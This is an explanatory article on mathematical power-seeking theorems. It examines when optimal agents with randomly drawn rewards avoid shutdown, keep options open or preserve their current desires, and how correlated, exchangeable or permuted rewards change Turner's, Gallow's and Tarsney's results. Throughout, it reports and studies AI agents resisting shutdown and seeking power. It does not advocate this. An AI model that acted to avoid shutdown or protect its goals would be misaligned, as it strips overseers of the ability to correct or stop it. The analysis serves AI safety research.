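# Power-seeking when rewards are smooth, correlated or otherwise not independent across states

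## Random rewards and the preference for keeping options open

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how optimal agents tend to behave across many possible goals. They show that, under certain conditions, it is optimal for most goals to choose a course that leaves the agent many further options over one that leaves it few or none, such as letting someone switch it off. The theorems formalize an older idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that some actions are useful for almost any end. For example, a traveller who has to reach a random point on the globe as fast as possible will probably start by driving to an airport.

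Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had argued informally that capable AI systems would resist shutdown and gather resources for this kind of reason. Sceptics, including Steven Pinker, replied that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Alexander Turner's *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019) turned the dispute into something that could be proved or refuted. He later reworked the paper with Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli into *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021).

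A claim about "most goals" requires a way to count goals. Turner's first theorems assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, which makes the rewards independent and identically distributed (IID). This assumption keeps the proofs short, but it is implausible for any goal that a person would write down. No complete published theory seems to cover the more natural case in which similar states get similar rewards. The IID case is still the place to start, because the calculations are easy and the later cases are described by how they differ from it.

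### States, policies and rewards

A Markov decision process, or MDP, models an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition rule. Each state fully describes the situation at one moment. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a state is roughly one frozen screen. The transition rule gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

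A reward function gives the agent a goal by assigning a number to each state, and the agent tries to accumulate that reward over time. Usually later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. The value of a policy at a state is the expected discounted total reward from that state onward, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value.

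A policy's visit distribution records the discounted time it spends in each state. If an agent passes through state s0, then s1, and then stays in s2 forever, its visit distribution has 1 at s0, γ at s1 and γ²/(1 − γ) at s2. The entries add up to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so policies differ only in how they divide this total among the states. A policy's value is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward of its state. The environment therefore determines which visit distributions are possible, and the reward function determines which of them is best.

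The state s2 in that example is an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. Absorbing states matter most to farsighted agents. As γ approaches 1, a policy's value multiplied by 1 − γ approaches its long-run average reward per step. An agent that maximises this average is indifferent to temporary rewards. If it ends in an absorbing state, its average reward is simply the reward of that state.

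The last ingredient is a reward distribution, a probability distribution over reward functions. It expresses uncertainty about which reward function an agent has. Once it is in place, "most goals favour this action" has an exact meaning. The optimality probability of an action a at a state s is

P(s, a, γ) = the probability, over reward functions R from the distribution, that some optimal policy for R takes a at s.

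### The shutdown choice

A small example shows how the theorems work. An agent can take one of two actions from its starting state. The first leads to a single absorbing state in which the agent is permanently switched off. The second leads to an intermediate state, from which the agent chooses one of m other absorbing states. These represent the different ways things could turn out if the agent kept running.

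Let the agent maximise average reward. It passes through the intermediate state once, so that state's reward drops out, and shutdown is optimal exactly when the shutdown state has the highest reward of the m + 1 absorbing states. Now let the rewards be IID from some continuous distribution. Continuity makes ties a matter of probability zero. Nothing sets the shutdown state's draw apart from the other m draws, so each of the m + 1 is equally likely to come out on top (this symmetry, exchangeability, is weaker than full independence). Hence

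P(shutdown is optimal) = 1/(m + 1).

An integral gives the same answer. If F(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x, then a shutdown reward of x beats all m rivals with probability F(x)^m. Averaging over x gives ∫ F^m dF = 1/(m + 1), whatever the shape of the common distribution. Shutdown is therefore optimal for a third of reward functions when it has two rivals, and for one in a hundred when it has 99. Turner proves the general version for deterministic environments in which every sensible course of action ends in an absorbing state, or in one where the agent can choose to stay for ever. Any set of these final states contains the best one with probability equal to the set's share of the total.

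Turner illustrates this with a gridworld from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The agent moves around a grid of eleven cells; the textbook rewards it for reaching one of them, and another is a trap with no way out. An optimal agent avoids the trap under the textbook's rewards, but other rewards would make the trap the best place to be. In Turner's version the agent can stay in any cell, so the trap is the best destination only if it has the highest of the eleven rewards. Farsighted optimal policies therefore avoid it for 10/11 of IID reward functions. This is the shutdown choice with m = 10. In *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a 2020 post, Turner repeats another point from the paper: if the agent will end up in the trap unless it acts to prevent this, prevention is optimal for the same 10/11 of reward functions, however elaborate it has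 to be, because even a thousand steps of preparation don't change the average reward over infinitely many steps.

The argument relies on counting final states, so its conclusion depends heavily on how the modeller divides the world into states. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised this with Turner in 2021, using Pac-Man as an example. If the final screen shows the board as it stood at the end, staying alive lets the agent reach a huge variety of final states, so most reward functions favour it. If every game ends on the same blank "game over" screen, there may be only one final state, and average-reward agents then need not generally prefer survival. Turner agreed, and also agreed that such agents are then a poor guide to how a clever player would behave. He suggested looking instead at agents that discount the future slightly.

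Discounting weakens the result without removing it. Take rewards that are uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown now has to beat a blend, (1 − γ) times the reward of the intermediate state plus γ times the best of the m final rewards. A uniform draw exceeds a number x with probability 1 − x, so the chance that shutdown wins is one minus the expected size of the blend:

P(shutdown is optimal) = 1 − (1 − γ)/2 − γm/(m + 1).

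For m = 2 this reduces to (3 − γ)/6. Turner's 2019 paper gives the same expression for a small example, but the version for general m is a routine extension and not a published theorem. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, where the two states have equal prospects, so it picks shutdown half the time. As γ rises towards 1, the probability of shutdown for m = 2 falls from 1/2 towards 1/3. For m = 10 and γ = 0.9 the probability is about 13 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the average-reward agent.

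Whether the reward distribution is continuous also matters. Turner reports that when every reward in the same example is 0 or 1 with equal chance, ties are common, and the action that corresponds to shutdown is optimal with probability 10/24 (splitting ties evenly) at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

### POWER

Optimality probability belongs to actions. Turner wanted a second measure, one that belongs to states and captures how much an agent can do from there. His starting point is the everyday sense of power as the ability to achieve goals in general. To measure that, draw a reward function at random, ask how well an optimal agent could do from the state, and average over the draws. The formal version, which Turner writes in capitals, is

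POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the optimal value at s for the reward function R. The subtraction removes the reward for being in s now, over which the agent has no control. The factor in front turns a discounted total into a reward per step, so that POWER does not blow up as γ approaches 1. At γ = 1 the formula means its limit.

Turner and his co-authors give a small example in the 2021 paper with uniform IID rewards, and it can serve as the shutdown choice with m = 2. At the shutdown state, the agent has no choice and collects the same reward r at every step, so V(s) is r/(1 − γ) and the formula gives the average of r, which is 1/2. At the intermediate state, the agent can pick the better of two lasting options, so its POWER is the expected maximum of two uniform draws. The larger draw lies below x with probability x², so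 its mean is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For n options, the same calculation gives n/(n + 1). POWER is therefore 3/4 with three options and 10/11 with ten, and each extra option adds less than the one before.

Here the intermediate state has POWER 2/3, and the action that leads to it is optimal with probability 2/3. The two values match by coincidence, because the reward distribution is uniform. Suppose instead that high rewards are more common, with F(x) = x². The POWER of the dead end rises to 2/3 and that of the two-option state to 4/5, but an average-reward agent still prefers shutdown with probability 1/3. This is because POWER depends on how large the rewards tend to be, while optimality probability for such an agent depends only on which reward is largest.

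Delay lowers POWER. Turner compares a state that offers two lasting options immediately with a state that offers three after a one-step wait. The first has POWER 2/3 at every discount rate γ. The second has POWER (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, because the agent has no control during the wait and more control afterward. This exceeds 2/3 only when γ is greater than 2/3, so which state has more POWER can depend on how patient the agent is.

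The definition also assumes that the agent plays perfectly, which gives some odd results. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, so you count as having the power to win the lottery. Turner and his co-authors acknowledge this in an appendix to the 2021 paper and sketch a variant that averages over the best policies an agent actually knows.

### Where POWER and optimality part

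Optimal agents do not seek POWER by definition, even though more options raise both numbers. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post that Turner wrote in late 2019 after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had found a flaw in his interpretation of his own theorem, gives a counterexample. Suppose you can go to college and then take up one of two careers, or go to trade school for a third. You can still attend college after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers open while college leaves only two, which gives trade school more POWER. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one for you, there is a two-in-three chance that the best one requires college, in which case it is optimal to go there straight away.

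The 2021 paper has an abstract version in an appendix, with uniform IID rewards and γ tending to 1. Action N leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and action NE to a state with POWER 2/3, yet N is optimal with probability 1/3 and NE with probability 2/3.

The following graph produces all four numbers. N leads to a state A, where the agent can stay forever or move on to B. NE leads straight to B, where the agent must choose between two absorbing states, C and D. From A the agent can settle in A, C or D, and the expected maximum of three draws is 3/4. From B it can settle only in C or D, and the expected maximum is 2/3. A has the highest reward of the three with probability 1/3, and in that case N is optimal. Otherwise the agent should end up in C or D, and going through A replaces one step at the best reward with one step at a lower reward. An agent that maximizes average reward would be indifferent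 to this detour, because a single step doesn't change an infinite average, but for an agent with γ just below 1 the lost step makes NE better.

Turner gave a more extreme case on AXRP, in which a device can teleport you anywhere on Earth except one spot, and waiting one step would let you upgrade it to reach that spot too. The upgrade would increase your power, but for almost every place you might want to be, you would go there without waiting for the upgrade.

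These examples limit what the theorems can establish. The 2019 paper ends with a result that appears to link POWER to optimality probability, but the link is partly circular, because a course of action contributes to POWER only through the reward functions for which it is optimal. The result divides the POWER of the starting state among the courses open to the agent and shows that a course with a much larger contribution is also much more likely to be optimal. With uniform rewards, a contribution 100 times as large guarantees a probability at least 50 times as large. In the shutdown choice with m = 2, the starting state has POWER 3/4 for a farsighted agent, of which shutdown contributes 1/4 and staying on 1/2. These contributions are the optimality probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3, each multiplied by 3/4. Turner conceded in the late 2019 post that the result was "a bit tautological", since nobody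 can work out the contributions without already knowing the optimality probabilities.

The claim about final states avoids this problem because its proof does not use POWER, so it is the one worth testing against other kinds of reward. When two actions lead to separate sets of final states, as in the shutdown choice, an average-reward agent with IID rewards is more likely to prefer the larger set.

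### The trouble with independent draws

A state in an MDP is a complete description of the world, so two states can differ only in the angle of a teacup. If rewards are IID and uniform on [0, 1], the expected gap between the rewards of those two states is 1/3, the same as between an intact world and a destroyed one. Goals that people can name usually give similar states similar values. Someone who wants a tidy kitchen values all the states with a tidy kitchen about equally, and ranks them above all the states with a filthy one.

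This matters because 1/(m + 1) treats each of the m final states as an independent chance to beat shutdown. If many of those states are nearly identical and a goal gives them nearly the same reward, they may provide far fewer than m independent chances. The simple count then overstates how likely a goal is to favor staying on, by an amount that depends on how rewards are correlated.

Turner knew that the assumption was strong. In the 2019 paper he explained that without identical distribution across states "we could not prove much of interest", because a reward distribution can be chosen to make optimal agents tend to go to any part of an environment. He also wrote that nobody expects engineers to install random goals, but the worry is that a random reward function tends to produce hostile behaviour, so a designer should have a specific reason to think the chosen one will not. This argument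 reasonably puts the burden of proof on the designer, but it does not show whether the gridworld's 10/11 is close to the right figure for reward functions that a designer might plausibly write.

In May 2023 he went much further in criticizing his earlier exposition of the theorems. In a note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects to the post's picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, which is a separate issue from the correlation between states.

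Turner tried to extend the results beyond IID rewards. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* lists the first paper's simplifying assumptions and marks the ones he had since relaxed. He had extended the results to stochastic environments. He had also found a new argument that, for agents that discount, one action is more likely to be optimal than another under IID rewards if the part of the environment it leads to contains an exact copy of everything the other leads to, plus more. The list includes the IID assumption but doesn't mark it as relaxed. The post originally included proof sketches for reward distributions that are not IID, but Turner removed them, noting that the real theorems probably looked different from what he had thought.

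He did not replace them with corrected versions. In the 2021 paper, Turner and his co-authors avoid the problem by taking any set of rewards, reassigning them among the states in every possible way, and asking what most of the reassigned versions favour.

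## What independence and identical distribution each contribute

The shutdown result depends on a symmetry between states that IID rewards have, as do many correlated rewards. Neither independence nor identical distribution gives 1/(m + 1) on its own. The result therefore doesn't need the full IID assumption, and reassigning the same rewards among the states is a promising way to avoid it.

### Exchangeable rewards

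Rewards are exchangeable if swapping the rewards of any two states leaves the joint distribution of all the rewards unchanged. In the shutdown choice, let R₀ be the shutdown state's reward and R₁ to Rₘ the rewards of its alternatives, and suppose that these rewards are exchangeable and that ties have probability zero. Swapping R₀ and R₁ turns the event "R₀ is the largest" into the event "R₁ is the largest". The swap does not change the joint distribution, so the two events are equally likely, and the same holds for every other alternative. Exactly one of the m + 1 rewards is the largest, so each has probability 1/(m + 1) of being the largest. The proof does not need independence because it never multiplies the probabilities of separate events.

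The same argument works for any set of final states, so Turner's general result about a set's share of the total also holds without independence.

The condition about ties matters. Suppose there are eleven final states, and every reward function gives ten of them a reward of 1 and the other 0, with each state equally likely to get the 0. These rewards are exchangeable, but if the agent flips a coin whenever both actions are optimal, it picks shutdown with probability 5/11 instead of 1/11, because shutdown is usually one of the ten states tied for the highest reward.

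Identical distribution without exchangeability guarantees almost nothing about how often shutdown has the highest reward. Suppose all the alternatives to shutdown have the same reward, drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to 100. Shutdown's reward is one higher, except that it is 1 when theirs is 100. Each state's reward is then uniform on the whole numbers 1 to 100, but shutdown has the highest reward 99 times out of 100, however many alternatives there are.

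### Equal correlation between all states

Exchangeable rewards can be strongly correlated, as long as every pair of states has the same correlation. A convenient example uses normal rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

Rᵢ = √r · Z + √(1 − r) · Eᵢ.

Here Z is a single standard normal draw for the whole reward function, and each Eᵢ is a separate standard normal draw for one state. The rewards of any two states then have correlation r. Z shifts the rewards of all states together, so some reward functions are high nearly everywhere and others low nearly everywhere.

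Z adds the same amount to every state's reward, so it cannot change their order. For any r below 1, shutdown is therefore still optimal for an average-reward agent with probability 1/(m + 1). For normal rewards of this kind, every optimality probability, in every MDP and at every discount rate, is also the same as with independent normal rewards. This is because all visit distributions have the same total, so adding a constant to every reward raises the value of every policy equally, and multiplying all the Eᵢ by √(1 − r) does not reorder the policies. The result follows directly from the definitions, though it does not seem to be a published theorem about power-seeking. Exchangeable rewards in general guarantee only the 1/(m + 1) result, which comes from counting final states, because a discounting agent's probabilities also depend on the shape of the distribution.

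What the correlation does change is how much the agent gains from having options. Write a(m) for the expected largest of m independent standard normal draws. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Z has mean zero and drops out of the average, so

expected best of m correlated rewards = √(1 − r) · a(m).

At r = 0.9 the factor is √0.1, or about 0.32. The best of a hundred options is then worth 0.79 standard deviations more than a typical one, compared with 2.51 under independence. The rewards average zero, so a dead end has POWER 0, and the POWER advantage of the state with a hundred options also falls to 32 per cent of its value under independence. The probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal stays at 100/101.

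Negative correlation makes options more valuable, but not by much. When m + 1 states all have the same correlation with one another, that correlation cannot be below −1/m, so the factor is at most √(1 + 1/m). The largest possible gain is 22 per cent with two alternatives to shutdown and half a per cent with a hundred.

Equal correlation across states changes POWER but not optimality probability. An agent that can stay on without losing reward behaves the same way at r = 0 and r = 0.9, but its behavior differs once staying on reduces its reward.

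### A head start for shutdown

Suppose the designer knows in advance that the shutdown state gets a bonus of b on top of its random reward. The rewards are no longer identically distributed, even if their random parts are independent. For normal rewards with common correlation r,

P(shutdown is optimal) = ∫ φ(x) · Φ(x + b/√(1 − r))^m dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. At b = 0 this gives 1/(m + 1) again. A fixed penalty on staying on has the same effect as a bonus on shutdown, so the formula also covers an agent that has to pay to keep running.

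With ten alternatives to shutdown and no bonus, staying on is optimal for 91 per cent of reward functions, whatever the correlation between rewards. Adding a bonus of one standard deviation to the reward for shutdown lowers this to 68 per cent if the rewards are independent, and to 8 per cent if their correlation is 0.9. Correlation therefore has no effect without the bonus, but it makes the preference for staying on much easier to overturn with one.

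The bonus needed to offset a given number of options depends on the distribution of the rewards. The following table gives the bonus, in standard deviations of a single reward, at which shutdown is optimal half the time for an average-reward agent. All the rewards are independent apart from the bonus.

| Distribution of rewards | 100 other options | 1,000,000 other options |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.7 | 1.7 |
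| Normal | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Pareto with exponent 3 | 4.4 | 129 |

In the last row, a reward exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for every x above 1. For normal rewards with r = 0.9 instead of 0, the two bonuses would be about 0.8 and 1.5.

These numbers differ so widely because the best of m draws comes from the upper tail, roughly at the level that a single draw exceeds once in m tries. For uniform rewards, this level soon approaches the top of the range. A bonus of half the range therefore gives shutdown at least even odds against any number of rivals, and a bonus of the whole range makes it always optimal. Normal rewards have no upper limit, but their tail thins out so quickly that the best of m grows only about as fast as the square root of ln m. With Pareto rewards of exponent 3, a value ten times as large is only a thousand times as rare, so a thousand times as many options make the typical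 best reward ten times as large. For a general exponent α, it grows as m^(1/α). Having many options therefore helps a lot if some outcomes are vastly better than the rest, but not much if the best outcomes are all about equally good.

None of this appears in the symmetric case, where the shape of the tail does not affect a farsighted agent's chance of preferring shutdown. A count of options can therefore give that chance exactly without measuring how easily a modest incentive would overturn the result.

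Shutdown can also start at a disadvantage. Turner considered the objection that seeking power might rarely be optimal for plausible goals, and suspected that the objection was wrong. His examples were agents rewarded for cleaning a room, creating a vaccine or making coffee. Such agents cannot earn any more reward once they are switched off. This is a good reason to expect them to resist shutdown, but it rests on shutdown's lower reward rather than on the number of other options. With one alternative and normally distributed rewards, a disadvantage of one standard deviation lowers the chance that shutdown is optimal from 50 to 24 per cent.

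### Gallow: independent desires with unequal spreads

Gallow's philosophy paper *Instrumental Divergence* also considers independence without identical distribution. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every possible world, and asks what she would probably choose if nobody knew what those desires were. He calls her desires "sampled randomly" if the numbers for all worlds are independent of one another, have the same mean and vary symmetrically around it. He also assumes that their distributions are continuous. The numbers need not be identically distributed, because some worlds may have a much wider spread than others. Under a stronger assumption, "sampled normally", they are IID draws from a normal distribution.

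Under the weaker assumption, the probability that shutdown is optimal need not be 1/(m + 1). If shutdown's reward hardly varies, shutdown is optimal only when the rewards of all m alternatives fall below the mean, which happens with probability 1/2^m. If shutdown's reward varies far more than the others, shutdown is optimal nearly every time its reward is above the mean, or about half the time. Gallow proves that the probability can't be lower than 1/2^m. It can't be higher than one half, because shutdown can't beat all the alternatives more often than it beats a single one, which it does half the time. With ten alternatives, the probability could be anywhere from about 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent.

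In Gallow's most sceptical result, Sia faces a one-off choice between two acts. If her desires are sampled randomly, she is equally likely to prefer either act, however many worlds each might lead to. The difference between the two expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent variables, each symmetric around the same mean. The weights sum to zero, so the difference is symmetric around zero. An act that leads to one of a hundred worlds at random is therefore no more likely to be preferred than an act that leads to one world for certain. In the shutdown choice, staying on is more likely to be optimal only because the agent can choose which of the m states it ends up in.

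This result requires the reward distribution to be symmetric around its mean. Suppose the rewards are IID from an exponential distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large. A single certain outcome has only about a 37 per cent chance of beating the average of a very large number of others, because most draws fall below the mean.

With more than two acts, the spread of their expected utilities matters. If Sia's desires are sampled normally, the expected utility of an act that leads to one world for certain has standard deviation σ, whereas that of an act that spreads its chances evenly over k worlds has standard deviation σ/√k. The wider spread makes the certain act more likely to be either the best or the worst of several. Gallow illustrates this with three acts that have equal means but different spreads, which Sia chooses about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time. He concludes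 that she is somewhat biased towards acts that leave less to chance. He does not think this favours survival or self-improvement, since a novel and disruptive agent may well make the future harder to predict.

Gallow does find a preference for keeping options open when later choices are involved. In his example Take or Wait?, a different prize is on offer each day, and the game ends as soon as Sia takes one. If her desires are sampled normally and she chooses a complete plan at the start, only one plan takes the first prize and all the others wait. If she instead decides day by day and correctly predicts her later choices, she compares the first prize with the best of the rest, which gives the same result. With n prizes, this is the shutdown choice with m = n − 1. Gallow writes that even when desires are only sampled randomly, the first prize's chance of beating all the others is "far less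 than 50%". That is true if the prizes have similar spreads, but random sampling alone allows the chance to be as close to 50 per cent as you like.

The same structure explains Gallow's result about desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and choose between two outcomes later, or adopt new desires that will certainly make her choose the first outcome. Gallow concludes that keeping her present desires has a better than even chance of being optimal. If the rewards are exchangeable, the chance is exactly 2/3, because keeping her desires leaves two possible endings and changing them leaves one, as in the shutdown choice with m = 2.

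However, having more options later does not necessarily mean a better chance of survival. In another of Gallow's examples, a safe choice keeps Sia alive but ends the game, while Russian roulette has a one-in-six chance of killing her and offers the same choice again if she survives. All else equal, she will probably play, because more plans begin that way. The extra plans count for less than extra prizes would, since she has only a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds. Gallow concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false. He agrees with Turner about keeping options open, at least when the rewards are IID, but disagrees about how much this implies about survival or resources in particular.

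### Tarsney: symmetry without independence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops independence but keeps the symmetry. He uses finite decision trees instead of MDPs. An agent that maximises expected utility moves through choices and chance events to one of at least three final outcomes. Its utility function assigns each outcome a value between 0 and 1, whereas Turner's agents accumulate rewards over time.

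Tarsney calls a utility function "randomly generated" if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, meaning that the utilities are exchangeable.
- It is regular: it gives positive probability to every set of utility functions that has positive volume, so it rules out no region of possible goals in advance.
- It is almost surely non-uniform: with probability 1, the agent is not indifferent between all the outcomes.

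He defends symmetry and regularity as expressions of ignorance about the agent's goals. He defends non-uniformity by arguing that a system indifferent to everything hardly counts as an agent. He explicitly declines to assume that utilities are independent or uniformly distributed, because ignorance alone does not justify either assumption.

His first proposition concerns nested choices, where one action makes available every lottery over outcomes that another does, and at least one more. A random agent is strictly more likely to take the action with more lotteries. For any lottery found only in the larger set, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set, and so do all sufficiently similar utility functions. By regularity, these functions together have positive probability. For every other utility function, the larger set is at least as good, and the agent flips a coin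 if the two are equally good.

Tarsney applies this to survival. If an agent that stays on can bring about the same results as its own destruction by doing nothing, survival gives it every option that shutdown does and usually more. When the shutdown choice includes such an option and there are no ties among the m + 1 outcomes, the probability of staying on is 1 − 1/(2(m + 1)). For m = 10, this is about 95 per cent, compared with 91 per cent without it.

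Whether one option can ever offer everything another does depends on how finely you describe the outcomes. Tarsney calls his assumption about doing nothing an idealisation. Gallow argues that the outcomes of real decisions are worlds that include what the agent chose, which the agent may care about. Two different acts then never lead to the same world, so neither can offer everything the other does. Tarsney also expects real options to be nested in this way rarely, if ever, because most choices close off something.

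The shutdown choice in its original form is not nested, since the action that keeps the agent running does not lead to the shutdown state. It falls under his third proposition, which allows relabelling. If swapping labels among the outcomes turns one action's lotteries into a subset of the other's, a random agent is at least as likely to take the action with the larger set. In this case, swapping the shutdown state with one the agent can reach by staying on is enough. The result follows from symmetry, but it does not guarantee that the agent is strictly more likely to take that action.

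Tarsney shows with an example that it cannot promise more. Going up gives outcome A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries. One gives A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6, which is the upper lottery with A and B exchanged. The other gives A with 1/6, B with 2/3 and C with 1/6. So going down offers a copy of everything above and an extra lottery besides. Yet an agent that prefers A to B goes up and one that prefers B to A goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway. (A strict preference returns if the relabelled set lies entirely in the interior of the larger one.)

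Symmetry also leaves some choices completely undetermined. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and you can either rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise any one to a probability of 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. If your utility is 1 for nine outcomes and 0 for the tenth, ruling out the tenth gives you an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 for the alternative. If your utility is 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, raising that outcome's probability gives you 1/4, compared with 1/9 for ruling one out. Tarsney uses the general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents prefer. Distributions that meet all three of his conditions can come as close as you like to either case, so a random agent will almost certainly prefer ruling out an outcome under one distribution and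 raising an outcome's probability under another.

He leaves the size of the tendency to future research, but says even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". He would most like to know how often an agent would seek power when doing so requires a large sacrifice and is unlikely to succeed. Exchangeability does not determine this frequency, which depends on the tail and on how much rewards differ within a single goal.

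### Whether ignorance justifies symmetry

In an online discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow defended his distribution as the most natural one he could come up with, and asked what the alternative should be. The question is fair, but his independence condition is a strong assumption for something meant to express ignorance, since it rules out any tendency for an agent to value similar worlds alike.

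Exchangeability is less extreme than independence. It lets you use the reward of one tidy kitchen to learn about the reward of another, but it requires you to learn exactly as much about the reward of a world in which the house has burned down. Anyone who thinks that agents usually value similar outcomes similarly will reject this, even if they have no idea which outcomes the agent likes.

For example, two tidy kitchens and a burned-down house could each have the same chance of any given reward, while the kitchens' rewards are strongly correlated with each other and only weakly with the house's. Swapping the house with one of the kitchens would put the strong correlation between a kitchen and the house, which gives a different distribution. The rewards are therefore not exchangeable, even though we haven't assumed that the agent prefers either tidiness or ruins.

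We may not know which outcomes the agent treats as similar, since an alien goal might group them in ways that no human would think of. Averaging over every relabelling of the outcomes with equal weight makes the distribution exchangeable again. Equal weights are right if all you have is a list of numbered outcomes with no descriptions. But if you know what the outcomes are, equal weights require you to think that an agent is just as likely to group a tidy kitchen with a burned-down house as with another tidy kitchen. Uncertainty about alien concepts does not justify that, and even slightly more weight on the familiar grouping is enough to break the symmetry.

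Ignorance about the goal also doesn't settle how to divide up the outcomes, which mattered in the Pac-Man example. Suppose a robot can shut down at any of a hundred spots on a factory floor or stay on and pursue one of ten other outcomes. If shutdown counts as a single outcome, exchangeability implies that it is optimal with probability 1/11. If each spot counts separately, the probability that shutting down somewhere is optimal rises to 10/11. Both calculations treat all their outcomes alike, so knowing nothing about the robot's goal gives no reason to prefer either. You could choose between them if you knew that few goals depend on where the robot shuts down, but that is again information about similarity.

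Tarsney's result about nested choices still holds without symmetry, because its proof uses only regularity and the coin flip. It holds even if similar outcomes get similar utilities, provided that they can differ at least slightly. But the extra choice may be worth very little. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome and another offers a choice between that outcome and a near-copy, with each equally likely to be better. The larger menu is strictly better half the time, and the agent flips a coin when the two menus tie, so it picks the larger one with probability 3/4. If the two rewards are normal with correlation 0.9999, the extra choice is worth about 0.006 standard deviations on average, so almost any penalty would make the agent give it up.

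## What holds for every distribution: the count over permuted rewards

Every result so far depends on a choice of reward distribution, and ignorance about the agent's goal doesn't settle that choice. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* avoids this problem by proving a result that applies to any distribution, even one that puts all its probability on a single reward function. However, the conclusion is about a family of rearranged versions of that distribution, and it can be false for the one you believe in.

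### Rearranging the rewards

A permutation φ of the states rearranges a reward function R into φ·R, which gives state φ(x) the reward that R gave x. The orbit of R is the set of all reward functions you can get this way. A distribution D over reward functions also has an orbit. If you draw a reward function from D and rearrange it by φ, the result follows a distribution φ·D, and the orbit of D is the set of these distributions for all φ. If the rewards are exchangeable, as IID rewards are, the orbit contains only D, because rearranging the rewards doesn't change their distribution.

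*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the idea with a tiny version of Pac-Man. The game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. The example assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings in every possible order.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
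| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is best in four of the six rows. Whenever death is best, swapping the values of the ghost and the cherry makes survival best.

The general argument has to compare sets of options that involve different states. An option here is a visit distribution. A set B contains a copy of a set A if some permutation of the states turns every option in A into an option in B. The permutation has to be an involution, meaning it swaps states in pairs and leaves the rest alone, so applying it twice restores the original order.

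Let φ be such a swap, and suppose that it also maps the agent's full menu of options onto itself. Suppose too that under R the best option in A is better than anything in B. Then:

1. Relabelling an option and the rewards together leaves its value unchanged. Under φ·R, the copy of A inside B is therefore worth exactly what A was worth under R.
2. Since φ undoes itself, A is now worth what its copy was worth under R, which was no more than the best of B.
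3. So under φ·R the best option in B is better than anything in A.

Every reward function that favours A thus has a partner that favours B. No two share a partner, because applying φ again recovers the original. Each orbit therefore contains at least as many reward functions that favour B as favour A.

The same pairing works for distributions. Write P_D(A) for the probability, under D, that some option in A is optimal. If D favours A, then

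P_φ·D(A) ≤ P_D(B) < P_D(A) ≤ P_φ·D(B),

so φ·D favours B, and by at least as wide a margin.

This motivates the paper's definition of "most". For two quantities f and g that depend on the reward distribution, f ≥ₘₒₛₜ g means that, in the orbit of every distribution, at least as many members have f > g as have f < g. This is slightly looser than the usual meaning of "most", since an even split also qualifies. It follows that at least half of each orbit satisfies f ≥ g.

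### The three results of 2021

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and b, at a state s. Let F(s | a) be the set of visit distributions open to an agent that starts at s and takes action a, and suppose F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | b).

- If the agent can't return to s after taking b, then a tends to lead to more POWER. For bounded rewards and every γ from 0 to 1, the expected POWER of the next state after a is ≥ₘₒₛₜ the expected POWER of the next state after b.
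- If the agent can reach the states beyond a and b only by taking one of these actions at s (or an action with identical effects), then a tends to be optimal: P(s, a, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(s, b, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

If a also offers an option outside the copy that is the single best choice for some reward function, then the reversed relations fail at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, meaning that at least one orbit has an outright majority for a.

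The proposition covers impatient agents as well as patient ones, but the copy must also match in timing. The shutdown choice does not meet this condition, because shutdown begins one step after the start, while the agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach the other final states. No relabelling can therefore turn the short route into one of the longer ones.

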